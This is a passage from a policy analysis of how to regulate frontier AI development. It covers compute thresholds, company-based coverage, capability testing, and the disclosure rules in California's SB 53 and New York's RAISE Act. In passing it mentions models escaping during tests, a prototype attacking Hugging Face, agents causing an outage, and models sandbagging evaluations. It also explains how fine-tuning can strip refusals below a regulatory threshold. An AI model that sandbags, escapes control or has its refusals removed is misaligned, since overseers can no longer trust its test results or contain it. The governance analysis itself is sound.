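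In the last row, a rule on both firms achieves the same level of safety, and both earn more than they would without regulation. The rule makes credible a promise they could have made to each other anyway, but which each would have gained by breaking and investing less. But the minimum for the developer has to be high enough. If it were only 0.10, and the minimum for the finished product were 0.40, safety would still fall to 0.40.

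The effect does not depend on these numbers. Laufer and colleagues solved 49,686 versions of the game in which the firms also bargain over the split, and found cases of backfiring under each of the three bargaining methods they tried. They also proved that some weak rule backfires whenever costs have this quadratic form and the unregulated market rewards some investment in both safety and performance. The fall in safety can be small, as in one of their examples, where a minimum of 0.49 reduces it from 0.50 to 0.49. In the version with safety alone, the fall is larger when the developer takes a larger share of the revenue.

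Several assumptions limit what a drafter can conclude from the game. It treats safety as a single quantity that the regulator can measure and the specialist can add to. Laufer acknowledges in a Fast Company article about the research, *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, that a downstream company cannot easily identify vulnerabilities inherited from the base model. If the specialist cannot repair what the developer neglects, it may fail to meet the standard, and the developer has less to gain from neglecting safety. Competition could also discourage neglect, since a specialist might switch to a safer model, but the proofs cover only one developer and one specialist.

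Backfiring in the game also requires a market that already pays for some safety, because if safety is zero without regulation, no rule can lower it. A hospital will pay for software that summarises notes accurately, but it has less reason to pay for a model that cannot attack another company's servers. Backfiring may therefore be a minor worry for dangers to outsiders, where the larger problem is that customers demand little protection.

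Laufer adds that the game does not measure the effect of any existing law. In the game, the developer gains nothing from using its own model, and no harm can occur before the product reaches the market. The game can help a drafter decide how to divide duties between a developer and its customers, but it does not apply to a model that stays in the laboratory.

### What suppliers did when implants failed

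In the 1980s a company called Vitek was the leading American maker of implants for the jaw joint. Each implant contained about five cents' worth of a polymer made by DuPont, which also sold its materials to many other industries. The implants began to break up inside patients, and in June 1990 Vitek went bankrupt. Patients then filed 651 lawsuits against DuPont, which had far more money. DuPont had earned only a few thousand dollars from supplying Vitek, and although it won every case that went to trial, the litigation took ten years and cost it more than $40 million.

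*When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) uses these events to study how liability affects invention at different points in a supply chain. Silicone suppliers faced similar lawsuits over breast implants at about the same time. DuPont, Dow Chemical and Dow Corning stopped selling materials for permanent implants. In a survey from the period, about 60 per cent of suppliers were unwilling to supply implant makers, and they gave fear of liability as their main reason.

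The study compared American patents for implants with patents for other medical devices, using applications filed between 1985 and 1995. It excluded jaw and breast implants to measure patenting for products that had not failed. After 1990, implant patenting fell by 36 per cent relative to patenting for other devices. Patents by American firms also fell relative to those by foreign firms, which had better access to foreign suppliers. This makes it less likely that a general loss of confidence in implants caused the decline.

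The suppliers' own research hardly changed. Galasso and Luo found no significant effect on patents for polymers, even at DuPont, and the version they published in 2022 reports the same contrast. They argue that a supplier leaves a market when the expected liability per unit exceeds what any buyer there would pay, but keeps inventing if its other markets are large enough to cover the cost of research. Implants were a tiny part of the polymer makers' business.

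Like DuPont, a frontier developer sells one general-purpose input to many industries. If medical customers brought in little revenue and a lot of liability, the developer could forbid medical use in its contracts and keep training the same model. Hospitals would lose a useful tool, and the model's capabilities would not change. This is close to what the central argument predicts.

The comparison has weaknesses, though. The plaintiffs identified no particular fault in the polymer that DuPont could fix, whereas an AI developer can often retrain a model or add safeguards. Some risky uses of AI are also too profitable to abandon. A developer that earns much of its income from agents that write software cannot respond to liability for agents by leaving that market, so it would have to make them safer, which is the purpose of the law. And the polymer makers did not expect the surge in liability,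 so the study does not show how they would have responded to a rule announced years ahead.

Other research gives the objection more support. In 1993 Viscusi and Moore found that large American manufacturers that spent more on liability insurance also tended to spend more on research. One reason may be that liability rewards firms for inventing safer designs. In *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo later found that leading medical device firms introduced fewer new products in categories where somebody had sued, but did not slow their patenting. Their results also suggest that the lawsuits led firms to develop safer devices.

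Liability therefore affects what companies invent, sometimes for the better. But the firms that responded this way made finished devices for a known purpose. The evidence is much less encouraging for distant suppliers with many other customers.

### Fuel prices and the engines that carmakers invented

Fuel taxes come closer to successfully steering research through rules on use. Drivers pay the tax for burning petrol, and it places no duty on the engineers who design engines. In *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency and Directed Technical Change*, Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2012) studied whether higher fuel prices nevertheless change what carmakers invent.

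The study covered patents from firms and other inventors in 80 countries. To leave out trivial inventions, it counted only those patented at all three main patent offices (European, Japanese and American). Since 1978 there had been about 6,500 such patents for "clean" technologies, such as electric and hybrid cars, and about 18,500 for "dirty" ones, meaning internal combustion engines.

Fuel prices differ between countries, mainly because of tax, and each carmaker sells in a different mix of countries. The researchers therefore estimated a separate fuel price for each firm. They weighted national prices by the size of each economy and by where the firm had taken out patents before the study period, as a stand-in for where it sold its cars (Hémous 2024, *Green Innovation*). They could then compare firms facing different prices in the same year, which helps to separate the effect of fuel prices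 from worldwide trends.

Firms facing higher fuel prices produced more clean patents and fewer dirty ones. Hémous, one of the researchers, estimates that a 10 per cent rise in the fuel price went with roughly 8 per cent fewer purely dirty patents (an elasticity of about −0.8). The number of patents for making combustion engines more efficient changed little, and the estimate for them was not statistically significant.

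Past research mattered too. Firms that already had many dirty patents tended to go on producing them, and so did firms whose inventors worked in countries with many such patents. Economists call this path dependence. Because of it, a government has to push harder to change the direction of research once an industry has committed to one.

Customers' preferences can have a similar effect without any tax. Later work by Aghion and others covered 8,562 firms in the car sector that held patents in 42 countries between 1998 and 2012. Firms whose customers cared more about the environment were more likely to innovate in clean technology, especially where competition was strong. Frontier AI companies compete hard for customers, so a change in demand could influence their research too.

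This is good evidence that imposing a cost on users can change what an industry develops. How well it applies to AI depends on three features of cars.

A fuel tax affects every buyer of a petrol car every time they drive, whereas a rule on AI in recruitment affects only a small part of the market for a general-purpose model. A charge on nearly all uses might have a stronger effect on what gets developed, but it would also discourage harmless uses.

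Second, a carmaker can replace a petrol car with an electric one that does much the same job. It is harder to separate a model's useful abilities, such as repairing software flaws, from its dangerous ones, such as exploiting those flaws. The comparison with cars is closer where substitutes exist, such as a narrower model that does the same work with less risk.

Third, carmakers earn their money by selling cars, and they do not use one engine to design the next. Fuel prices could therefore affect nearly all of their reason for doing the research. A rule on use could do the same for many ordinary AI products, but not for a capability that the developer wants for itself.

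### What AI developers have changed so far

The closest direct test for AI comes from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has restricted how organisations collect and use personal data since 2018. *Data-Biased Innovation* (Frey, Presidente and Andres, 2024) sorts AI technologies by how much data they need and examines patent applications from 57 countries between 2010 and 2021. After the GDPR, applicants with more exposure to the EU market filed more patents for methods that use less data and fewer for methods that need a lot of it.

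A law changed the direction of AI research, but mainly at firms based in the EU. AI patenting there also appears to have fallen overall, and established companies strengthened their position. Over the 2010s, the wider field moved towards methods that use more data, whereas the law encouraged methods that use less.

The finding is uncertain. *The Impact of the GDPR on AI Innovation* (Rydfors, 2025), a student thesis, compared Sweden, Germany and the Netherlands with Canada and Israel and found no significant effect on the number of AI patents or on the shift to data-saving methods. A thesis on three EU countries is weaker evidence than a study of 57 countries, but the disagreement is a reason not to rely heavily on either. Both datasets also end in 2021, before ChatGPT was released, and because frontier developers can keep their training methods secret, patents are a poor guide to what they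 do.

The GDPR is also an imperfect example of a rule on use, because it covers personal data in training as well as in finished products. In June 2024, Meta paused a plan to train its models on Europeans' public posts after the Irish data protection authority asked it to. Meta went ahead the following year. The law changed the plan because it applied to the training itself.

Rules that apply to products have more often changed where companies release them than what companies develop. Google launched its chatbot Bard in the United States and Britain in March 2023 but did not offer it in the EU until July, after questions from the Irish data protection authority. Apple kept its Apple Intelligence features off iPhones in the EU until spring 2025, citing the EU's competition rules for large platforms. In July 2024 Meta announced that it would withhold its upcoming image-and-text models from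 the EU because it found European regulation unpredictable, and it released them elsewhere that September.

In all three cases the company had finished or nearly finished developing the product, and it continued its work while Europeans waited. The American order that led Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026 also changed who could use them after Anthropic had already built them.

China offers better evidence that a rule on products can affect training. Its rules for public AI services require the output to respect "core socialist values". The Chinese company DeepSeek published its R1 model in January 2025. Even when people ran the model on their own computers, it avoided subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests or gave the official view, so the behaviour was in the trained parameters, not only in a filter on DeepSeek's website. The American company Perplexity retrained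 the model to remove this behaviour.

The Chinese example supports part of the objection. A government that controls access to a large market can get developers to train models to behave in a certain way. But while the rule affected what R1 would say, it did not stop DeepSeek from building a highly capable model.

None of these cases involves a developer giving up a dangerous capability because of a rule on use. This is weaker evidence than it may seem that such rules don't affect development, because companies seldom announce projects they decided not to start, and even a fully effective rule might leave no public record. A legislature could learn more by asking developers confidentially which planned capabilities they had dropped and why.

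### Steering research deliberately

The economist Daron Acemoglu argues that governments can and should influence the direction of technology. His theoretical work on climate change, a starting point for Aghion and colleagues, shows how an unregulated market can become stuck with dirty technology. Firms experienced in it find it more profitable to continue, and they do not pay for the damage it causes. Acemoglu and his co-authors recommended a carbon tax and subsidies for clean research. The subsidies could be temporary, because firms would continue with clean technology once they had enough experience to make it profitable.

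Acemoglu has since applied the idea to AI. In *Power and Progress* (2023), he and Simon Johnson argue that companies invest too much in technology that replaces or monitors workers and too little in tools that make them more productive. Their proposed remedies include subsidies for more useful research, and tax reform so that employers no longer save tax by replacing a worker with a machine. They also recommend taxing digital advertising, to weaken the business model that rewards companies for collecting personal data, and giving workers more say in how employers use technology.

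Acemoglu is mainly concerned with jobs and inequality, and these tools would do little to keep a model from escaping during a test. But a government could use the same method to improve safety, by funding research on containing and monitoring AI agents or promising to buy systems that meet a demanding safety standard. Path dependence is a reason to do this early, before developers have committed their staff and chips to another approach.

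Subsidies increase one kind of research without necessarily reducing another. A company that expects large gains from automating its own research could accept public money for safety work and continue the automation as well. Discouraging a line of research requires a charge or a limit. Fuel is easier to tax than dangerous AI research, because a tax office can measure litres of petrol and nearly every litre does similar damage. Dangerous AI research has no comparable unit, and when a company uses its own model, there is no sale to tax. To influence this work, a government would need to base the charge or limit on something the developer uses whether or not it sells anything, such as computing power or its research budget.

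## Choosing which models or companies a rule on development covers

A legislature can use computing power or research budgets to decide whom a rule on development covers. It can also set a capability threshold, which imposes a duty once tests show that a model has a certain ability, such as carrying out cyberattacks unaided. The choice affects how many developers have to comply, how early the rule applies to them and which dangerous models it misses.

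A rule on development needs to specify when its duties begin as well as whom it covers. The EU AI Act identifies the most capable models by their training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train them, but most of its duties depend on placing a model on the market. A rule that copied both the EU's compute threshold and its market trigger would therefore not be a rule on development. California's SB 53, by contrast, covers a developer that has trained, or started to train, a model above its compute threshold.

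### Estimating training compute

Developers count training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as single additions or multiplications. For many language models, two numbers that the developer knows in advance give a good estimate. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the usual formula:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) processed in training, including repeats. The six is the approximate number of operations each parameter takes part in for each token, with about two when the model makes a prediction and about four more when the training process calculates how to correct the model.

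A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is well above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ but about a third of California's 10²⁶. Meta's Llama 3 405B is almost exactly this size. The Austrian regulator RTR puts its training compute at about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, according to Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*.

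A provider can work out the same total from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. At half their peak speed, 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips would take about 53 days to train the model in the example. The Commission accepts any method that the provider believes is accurate to within 30 per cent.

The formula is for dense models, which use every parameter for every token. Many newer models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for each token, and the calculation should include only those. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for each token, and the company trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula therefore gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Counting all 671 billion parameters would give 6 × 10²⁵ and wrongly put the model above the EU's threshold.

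A legislature also has to decide which computation counts. The Commission includes training after the main run and generating private synthetic data (training material written by another model). A developer that generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten must count the computation used for all 100. It can leave out safety tests, failed experiments and the training of a larger model that served as a teacher.

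*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) advised regulators to count only pretraining compute, because post-training usually added about 1 per cent and many firms repeated it. That advice is now outdated. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) reports that by mid-2025 industry observers put post-training at 10 to 20 per cent of total training compute and expected its share to grow.

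### What each line does

| Line | What happens above it | Exceptions and changes |
|---|---|---|
| 10²³ FLOP (EU guideline) | The Commission normally treats the model as general-purpose if it generates language, or makes images or video from text | Only indicative: a narrow model above the line is outside, and a versatile one below it can be inside |
| 10²⁵ FLOP (EU AI Act) | The law presumes systemic risk, and the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will cross the line | The provider can contest the presumption; the Commission can designate models below the line and can amend the number |
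| 10²⁶ FLOP (California's SB 53) | The developer becomes a "frontier developer", with heavier duties if it and its affiliates earned over $500 million in the previous year | A state department reviews the definitions every year, but only the legislature can change them |

Developers have even the basic duties of documentation and copyright policy only for models above the lowest compute threshold. The Commission set this at 10²³ FLOP because that is the typical training compute for a model with a billion parameters and a large amount of training data. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose, even if its developer used 10²⁴ FLOP to train it.

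At 10²⁵ floating-point operations of training compute, the burden of proof shifts to the provider. The provider can submit test results, for instance, to argue that its model is less capable than the compute suggests, but it has to comply while the Commission considers the argument. Its safeguards do not exempt it, because the Commission regards them as a way of managing the risk, not as evidence that there is none.

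Under a separate test, a firm that modifies someone else's model normally becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, as Arnold & Porter explain. For the model in the example, that is 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A firm that does not know the original figure uses a third of the relevant EU threshold, according to the law firm Freshfields. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) puts fine-tuning, the usual way to adapt a model, at less than 1 per cent of pretraining compute. Someone could therefore train away a model's refusals and remain far below the threshold for becoming a provider.

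None of these thresholds appears to have changed since the rules took effect. The Commission raised its guideline to 10²³ during consultation because the earlier, lower figure rested partly on academic models that it thought the Act should not cover. This July's amendments to the Act left the duties for general-purpose models on schedule, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). California's first annual review is due by 1 January 2027. The United States also had a federal reporting threshold of 10²⁶, and a lower one of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but President Trump revoked the order that set them in January 2025.

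### Why regulators start with compute

A developer that reserves tens of thousands of chips for several months knows roughly how much computation it will use before it starts. Heim and Koessler consider this one of the main advantages of a compute threshold. A regulator can learn of a training run in advance, and the developer can protect the model against theft during training. A firm that rents out the chips can confirm how much computation was used without seeing the training data or the model's design.

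Compute also costs money, so a high compute threshold exempts small developers. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that the chips for a final training run cost about $7 million at 10²⁵ FLOP and $70 million at 10²⁶. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, favours exempting small developers because it limits the rule's harm to competition. Developers also can't easily evade the threshold, because using less compute with the same methods produces a weaker model.

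Compute is an indirect measure of risk. More compute reduces a model's errors in prediction, fewer errors usually mean greater abilities, and greater abilities usually mean greater risk. Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. They would use it only as a first filter, to decide which developers must notify the government and examine their models closely. They would then base most of the safeguards on what the developers find. The EU's Digital Services Act similarly uses a threshold of 45 million monthly users to decide which online platforms must assess their risks.

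How accurate the filter has to be depends on the duties it triggers. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that if the only duty is to register a model, a mistake means a little paperwork for some company. This is a good defence of a notification rule but a weaker one of the EU's threshold, which triggers much heavier duties.

### How a compute threshold goes out of date

In 2024, Sara Hooker, then head of a research laboratory at the AI company Cohere, published the best-known critique of these thresholds, *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. She objected that no government had justified its choice of number, and that small models were increasingly outperforming large ones. One of her examples is Falcon 180B, which did worse than Llama 3 8B despite having more than twenty times as many parameters.

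The example is weaker evidence than it looks, because training compute depends on the amount of data as well as model size. Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion tokens and Meta used about 15 trillion, so the formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Falcon and 7 × 10²³ for Llama. Llama, the better model, still needed only about a fifth of Falcon's compute. This gap is smaller than the gap in model size, but it supports her point.

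Better methods are the main reason for such gaps. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months, or falling by a little less than threefold a year. Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and the compute needed to produce that ability falls threefold a year. A developer could reproduce it with 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP after one year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two. After about 2.1 years (log 10 ÷ log 3), it would take less than 10²⁵ FLOP, so a model with that ability could fall outside the EU's presumption as well as California's threshold.

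The rate is uncertain. Epoch AI's range was a halving every five to 14 months, which would put the crossing at between 1.4 and 3.9 years. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in January 2025 that the fall had reached about fourfold a year, which gives 1.7 years. Even at the slowest rate in that range, the number would need revising within one or two terms of a legislature.

Heim and Koessler report that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year since 2010. Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At the same pace, the largest runs a year later would have used about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, although this is an extrapolation and developers seldom publish the figures. A fixed compute threshold therefore covers more models every year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that by the end of 2028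 about 165 models will have passed 10²⁵ FLOP and 81 will have passed 10²⁶.

A regulator updating the compute threshold has to decide whether to keep covering the same level of ability, which means lowering the threshold as that ability takes less compute to reach, or to keep covering only the frontier, which means raising it as the largest training runs grow. At the rates above, a threshold of 10²⁶ would after three years fall to 3.7 × 10²⁴ in the first case or rise to 6.4 × 10²⁷ in the second, a roughly 1,700-fold difference.

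Hooker favours combining an index of several risk measures with a threshold that adjusts automatically to the models released each year. This would keep the number of covered models manageable, but a model that can help someone make a weapon does not become harmless when newer models overtake it. It might become less dangerous if society improves its defences, as Heim and Koessler point out, and the threshold would then not need to fall as fast as the compute required for that ability.

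### Three ways to add ability below the line

Distillation trains a small model to imitate the answers of a larger one, called the teacher. Suppose a firm trains a model of 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, including a trillion generated by the 400-billion-parameter model from the earlier example. Training the small model takes 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP. Generating the trillion tokens takes about 8 × 10²³, because generating a token takes two operations per parameter, while training on one takes six. The total is about 1.5 × 10²⁴, far below the EU's threshold, because the firm doesn't have to count the 3.6 × 10²⁵ used to train the teacher.

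In *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) doubt that a distilled model loses all the risks of the model it was distilled from. They read the Commission's guidelines as treating a distilled model as part of the original if the same provider makes it, but not if someone else does. The duties that apply to a small model could then depend on who trained it. The paper was written for a think tank, and the project's supporters included Amazon and Microsoft.

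Reinforcement learning rewards a model for solving problems correctly, and developers use it to train models to reason at length before they answer. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was an early success. Ball and Ramakrishnan think its small version, o1-mini, almost certainly used less than 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, yet it beat many frontier models at mathematics and programming. DeepSeek's R1 followed four months later with results close to those of o1. DeepSeek built R1 on its V3 model, so training it probably took less than half of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

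Models of this kind also perform better with more computation at run time, which thresholds for training compute don't count. According to *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), extra run-time computation could raise a model below the threshold to the level of models above it, though a model of GPT-4's standard given 100,000 times the usual computation might waste most of it. Adding run-time computation to the legal test would be awkward because the total depends on how someone uses the model. The same model could be under the threshold for a quick question and over it for a month of research.

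Automated AI research could make these problems worse. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer using a model above the threshold to discover a much more efficient design, then training a successor that falls below the threshold. A legislature would have to decide whether the rule covers the successor because it covered the predecessor, and whether the answer changes if people did half the work.

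A compute threshold is reasonably good at finding the developers who are likely to reach a dangerous ability first, but poor at finding those who reproduce it later. Leading models have consistently been those with the most training compute, according to Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, which was published when GPT-4 was still current. The objections based on R1 and distillation concern later developers, since R1 came after o1 and distillation needs an existing teacher model. Missing these developers matters more for weapons and cyberattacks than for a danger that arises only at the frontier.

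Meyers and colleagues suggest counting users instead, since more people are exposed to a popular model and the number is harder to manipulate. That might suit a rule on released products, but it doesn't help with development, because a model in training has no users and one used only inside the company may have only a few hundred.

### Covering the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid most of these calculations with a company-based rule, which covers a developer as a whole. Their sample wording applies to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development of general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The figure is illustrative. Because planned spending counts, the rule can apply before a company has trained anything. They counted between five and ten firms at the frontier in the United States.

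One argument for covering companies rather than individual models is that frontier developers resemble banks. Regulators can approve a medicine as a product because it does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. They supervise a bank as a whole institution because its products can become risky overnight if the bank is badly managed. An AI developer likewise keeps changing its models, and a flaw in its internal security can affect all of them.

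Some dangers do not come from any single model. A foreign government might steal an unpublished training method, or an employee might sabotage the systems that monitor the models. A company might also have one model that is a skilled agent but lacks knowledge of dangerous biology, and a weaker one that has the knowledge but cannot act on it. Each might pass its own assessment, even though the two could do serious harm if used together.

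A rule that applies to individual models must also define when a modified model counts as a new one. A rule that applies to companies can avoid this question by requiring developers to report regularly on whatever they are training, storing or running. Such a rule would have covered the research prototype that attacked Hugging Face, and nobody would have had to estimate the prototype's training compute. It could also have covered OpenAI's test environments.

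The obvious way to evade such a rule is to split the company. A developer could spread $1.8 billion of research spending over two subsidiaries, each of which spends $900 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators are already familiar with this tactic. Banking law has tests for companies under common control, and labour law can treat linked businesses as a single employer. An artificial split would also be easy to notice because there are so few firms at the frontier.

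That deals with sham spin-offs but not real ones. If a team leaves a large developer with its expertise and raises $200 million from new investors, the new firm isn't evading the rule but is too small to be covered. Mergers create the opposite problem, because two developers that each spend $600 million would come under the rule on the day they merged, although their models had not changed. A transition period would deal with that. It is harder to say whose spending counts when a cloud company owns a minority of a developer and provides its chips, or when two firms share the cost of a training run. A statute should settle these cases in advance, because research budgets, like FLOP counts, are open to dispute.

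Research spending is a better measure than revenue for a rule that is meant to apply before a sale. SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers with large revenues, but a well-funded laboratory may have almost no revenue. Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024, had raised about $3 billion by the spring of 2025 without selling a product.

Small developers are the most serious problem for a company-based rule. DeepSeek put the cost of the chips for V3's final training run at less than $6 million. That figure excludes staff and earlier experiments, but it suggests that a company can build a capable model without a billion-dollar budget. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that a company-based rule will not be enough if dangerous abilities spread widely, and they have no very good answer for the models it leaves out. Strict limits on who may possess powerful models would threaten personal liberty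 and might not work without international agreement. The two are more confident about investing to protect critical infrastructure. They add that the largest developers would still need their own rules, because new kinds of risk are likely to appear at those companies first.

Lawfare reports that the US executive branch is considering a self-regulatory organisation for AI, an industry body whose rules would legally bind every frontier developer. Someone would still have to define "frontier developer" to determine which companies the rules cover.

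### Waiting for a test result

Regulating models by what they can do seems natural if the worry is that one could design a pathogen or break into a power station. The EU AI Act comes close to this in principle. Legally, a model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Exceeding the compute threshold only creates a presumption that it does. But this definition is relative, so a model might stop qualifying when better ones appear. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have a federal AI standards centre develop a definition based on the capabilities that matter for particular risks.

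A model must exist before anyone can test it, and Heim and Koessler regard forecasts of what a planned model will be able to do as highly unreliable. A rule that depended only on test results would therefore begin partway through training at the earliest, too late to require the developer to secure the computers before the run began.

A test can also miss an ability the model has. If a model succeeds at an attack once in every hundred attempts, a tester who makes 50 attempts has about a 60 per cent chance of seeing no success. With 300 attempts the chance falls to about 5 per cent, but an attacker can make thousands. Small changes in the wording of a task, or tools that the tester did not think to provide, can also alter the result.

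Companies could exploit these weaknesses by choosing easy tests or training a model to do badly on the official ones. The model itself might underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. Ball and Ramakrishnan worry most about developers that prefer not to look for dangerous abilities. A law that imposes expensive duties only when a developer finds such an ability gives developers a reason not to look, and the public still depends heavily on them to investigate their own models.

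Legislators have few agreed tests to write into a statute. As of October 2026, the Commission had not yet asked Europe's standards bodies for standards on general-purpose models, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that the Parliament keeps up to date.

Most of these problems are less severe if the capability threshold comes after a compute or company trigger. The trigger can oblige a developer to run the tests, and the results can then decide which further duties apply. Heim and Koessler recommend this arrangement. Developers would no longer gain by not testing, but they could still gain by testing badly, so much depends on who conducts the tests. Ball and Ramakrishnan would also consider a backstop for any developer, however small, whose model clearly shows a highly dangerous ability. Such a rule could apply to firms that the other triggers miss, but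 only after somebody had noticed the ability.

### Four models under three triggers

Suppose a developer that spends $5 billion a year on AI research sells the 400-billion-parameter model from the first example. It has also used 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train a larger model that only its staff use. Another firm, with a research budget of $50 million, distils the public model into the small one described above. A start-up spends $30 million on a protein-design model with 20 billion parameters, trained on 2 trillion tokens of biological data using 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP.

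| Model | Training compute | Company spending over $1 billion | Tested capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large public model | Above the EU's line, below California's | Covered | Covered if tests find the ability |
| Internal research model | Above both lines, but the EU's duties may not apply because the model is not on the market | Covered | Covered only if the law requires tests of internal models |
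| Small distilled model | Below both lines | Not covered, but would be if the large developer had made it | Covered if someone tests it and finds the ability |
| Start-up's biology model | Below both lines, though above the revoked American line for biology | Not covered | Covered only if the law includes specialised models and a suitable test exists |

For large developers, basing coverage on the company's budget is the simplest and most reliable approach, especially for internal models. A legislature could also cover companies that exceed a compute threshold, so that the rule would apply to a newcomer planning a very large training run even if the company's budget was below $1 billion.

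Changing the compute thresholds would do little to bring the two smaller models under the rule. A general threshold low enough to cover the biology model would also cover language models with only a billion parameters. A separate threshold for biology is possible, but Heim and Koessler are unsure that it makes sense. Specialised biological tools typically need about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models, so many laboratories could exceed a low threshold, and data quality may matter more than the amount of compute.

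A power to designate individual models would be more precise. The Commission can already impose the systemic-risk duties on a general-purpose model below the 10²⁵ threshold if it finds that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It could use this power on the distilled model once that model was on the EU market, but not on the start-up's model, which does only one kind of work and so is not general-purpose.

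## Writing duties to disclose and assess risk before release

Once a law covers a developer before its first sale, the mildest duty it can impose is to assess a model's risks and report them, since the company can continue its work while the government learns something about it. California has had such a law since January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. The EU has a Code of Practice for the most capable models, and a bill in the US Senate would let federal officials examine models directly. How much developers disclose under these rules depends on what they must report, to whom and when, and on what happens if a report is poor.

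### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) puts most of its duties on large frontier developers, which it defines by training compute and revenue. Each must publish and comply with a frontier AI framework, which describes how the developer assesses and manages catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the security of unreleased models, the use of outside assessors and the risks of internal use. A developer that makes a material change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and justify the change.

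The Act defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A model must be capable of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. It must do so in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

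When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results. It must also send the California Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, a summary of "any assessment" of the risks from using its models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses. The summaries sent to the agency are confidential. An earlier version of the bill would have made the assessments of internal use public, according to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025).

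The word "any" weakens the quarterly duty to send summaries of assessments, because the Act lets each developer's framework set how often the developer assesses its internal use. A company whose framework provides for one assessment a year may have only one summary to send that year.

Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. If a large developer fails to report, misleads the public about its risks or breaks its own framework, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Legislators had cut the maximum from $10 million. A $1 million penalty is 0.005 per cent of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $20 billion.

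The Act also protects employees who report a serious danger or a breach of the law. A large developer must give them an anonymous internal channel and monthly updates on what it has done about their report. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to a dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. But this protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises the late amendments that narrowed the protection to this group. The amendments also removed contractors, according to the committee's analysis.

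At OpenAI, the engineers who repaired the outage that the agents caused in early July might not have qualified for whistleblower protection, and staff at an outside contractor such as Irregular would not. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report a breach of the law, but that is little help if the danger they report breaks no law.

### New York, the EU and the Senate bill

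New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The text, published by the New York State Senate (2026), repeats much of SB 53 almost word for word, but several changes make it stricter.

New York developers must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it has happened or learning enough to reasonably believe so. California's 15 days run from "discovering" the incident, which SB 53 does not define, so a company might gain time by investigating slowly. New York developers need the state's agreement to report on internal use less often than every three months. Large developers must also file a statement identifying themselves and their main owners, renew it every two years and pay a share of the cost of supervision. A new office in the Department of Financial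 Services will run the scheme and can add reporting requirements without new legislation.

New York's law is weaker in that its final version has no whistleblower protection and no third-party audits (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*).

The EU's Code of Practice goes further on paper. Developers sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act, and those that don't sign, such as Meta, must show compliance in another way. Signatories commit to assess systemic risks throughout a model's life cycle and to continue developing, selling or using the model only if they judge those risks acceptable, a condition that neither state law contains. But *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that each company defines its own risk tiers and criteria for acceptable risk. A company owes a detailed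 report on a model only when it places the model on the market. For a model that the company keeps in-house, officials mainly see a general description of its procedures.

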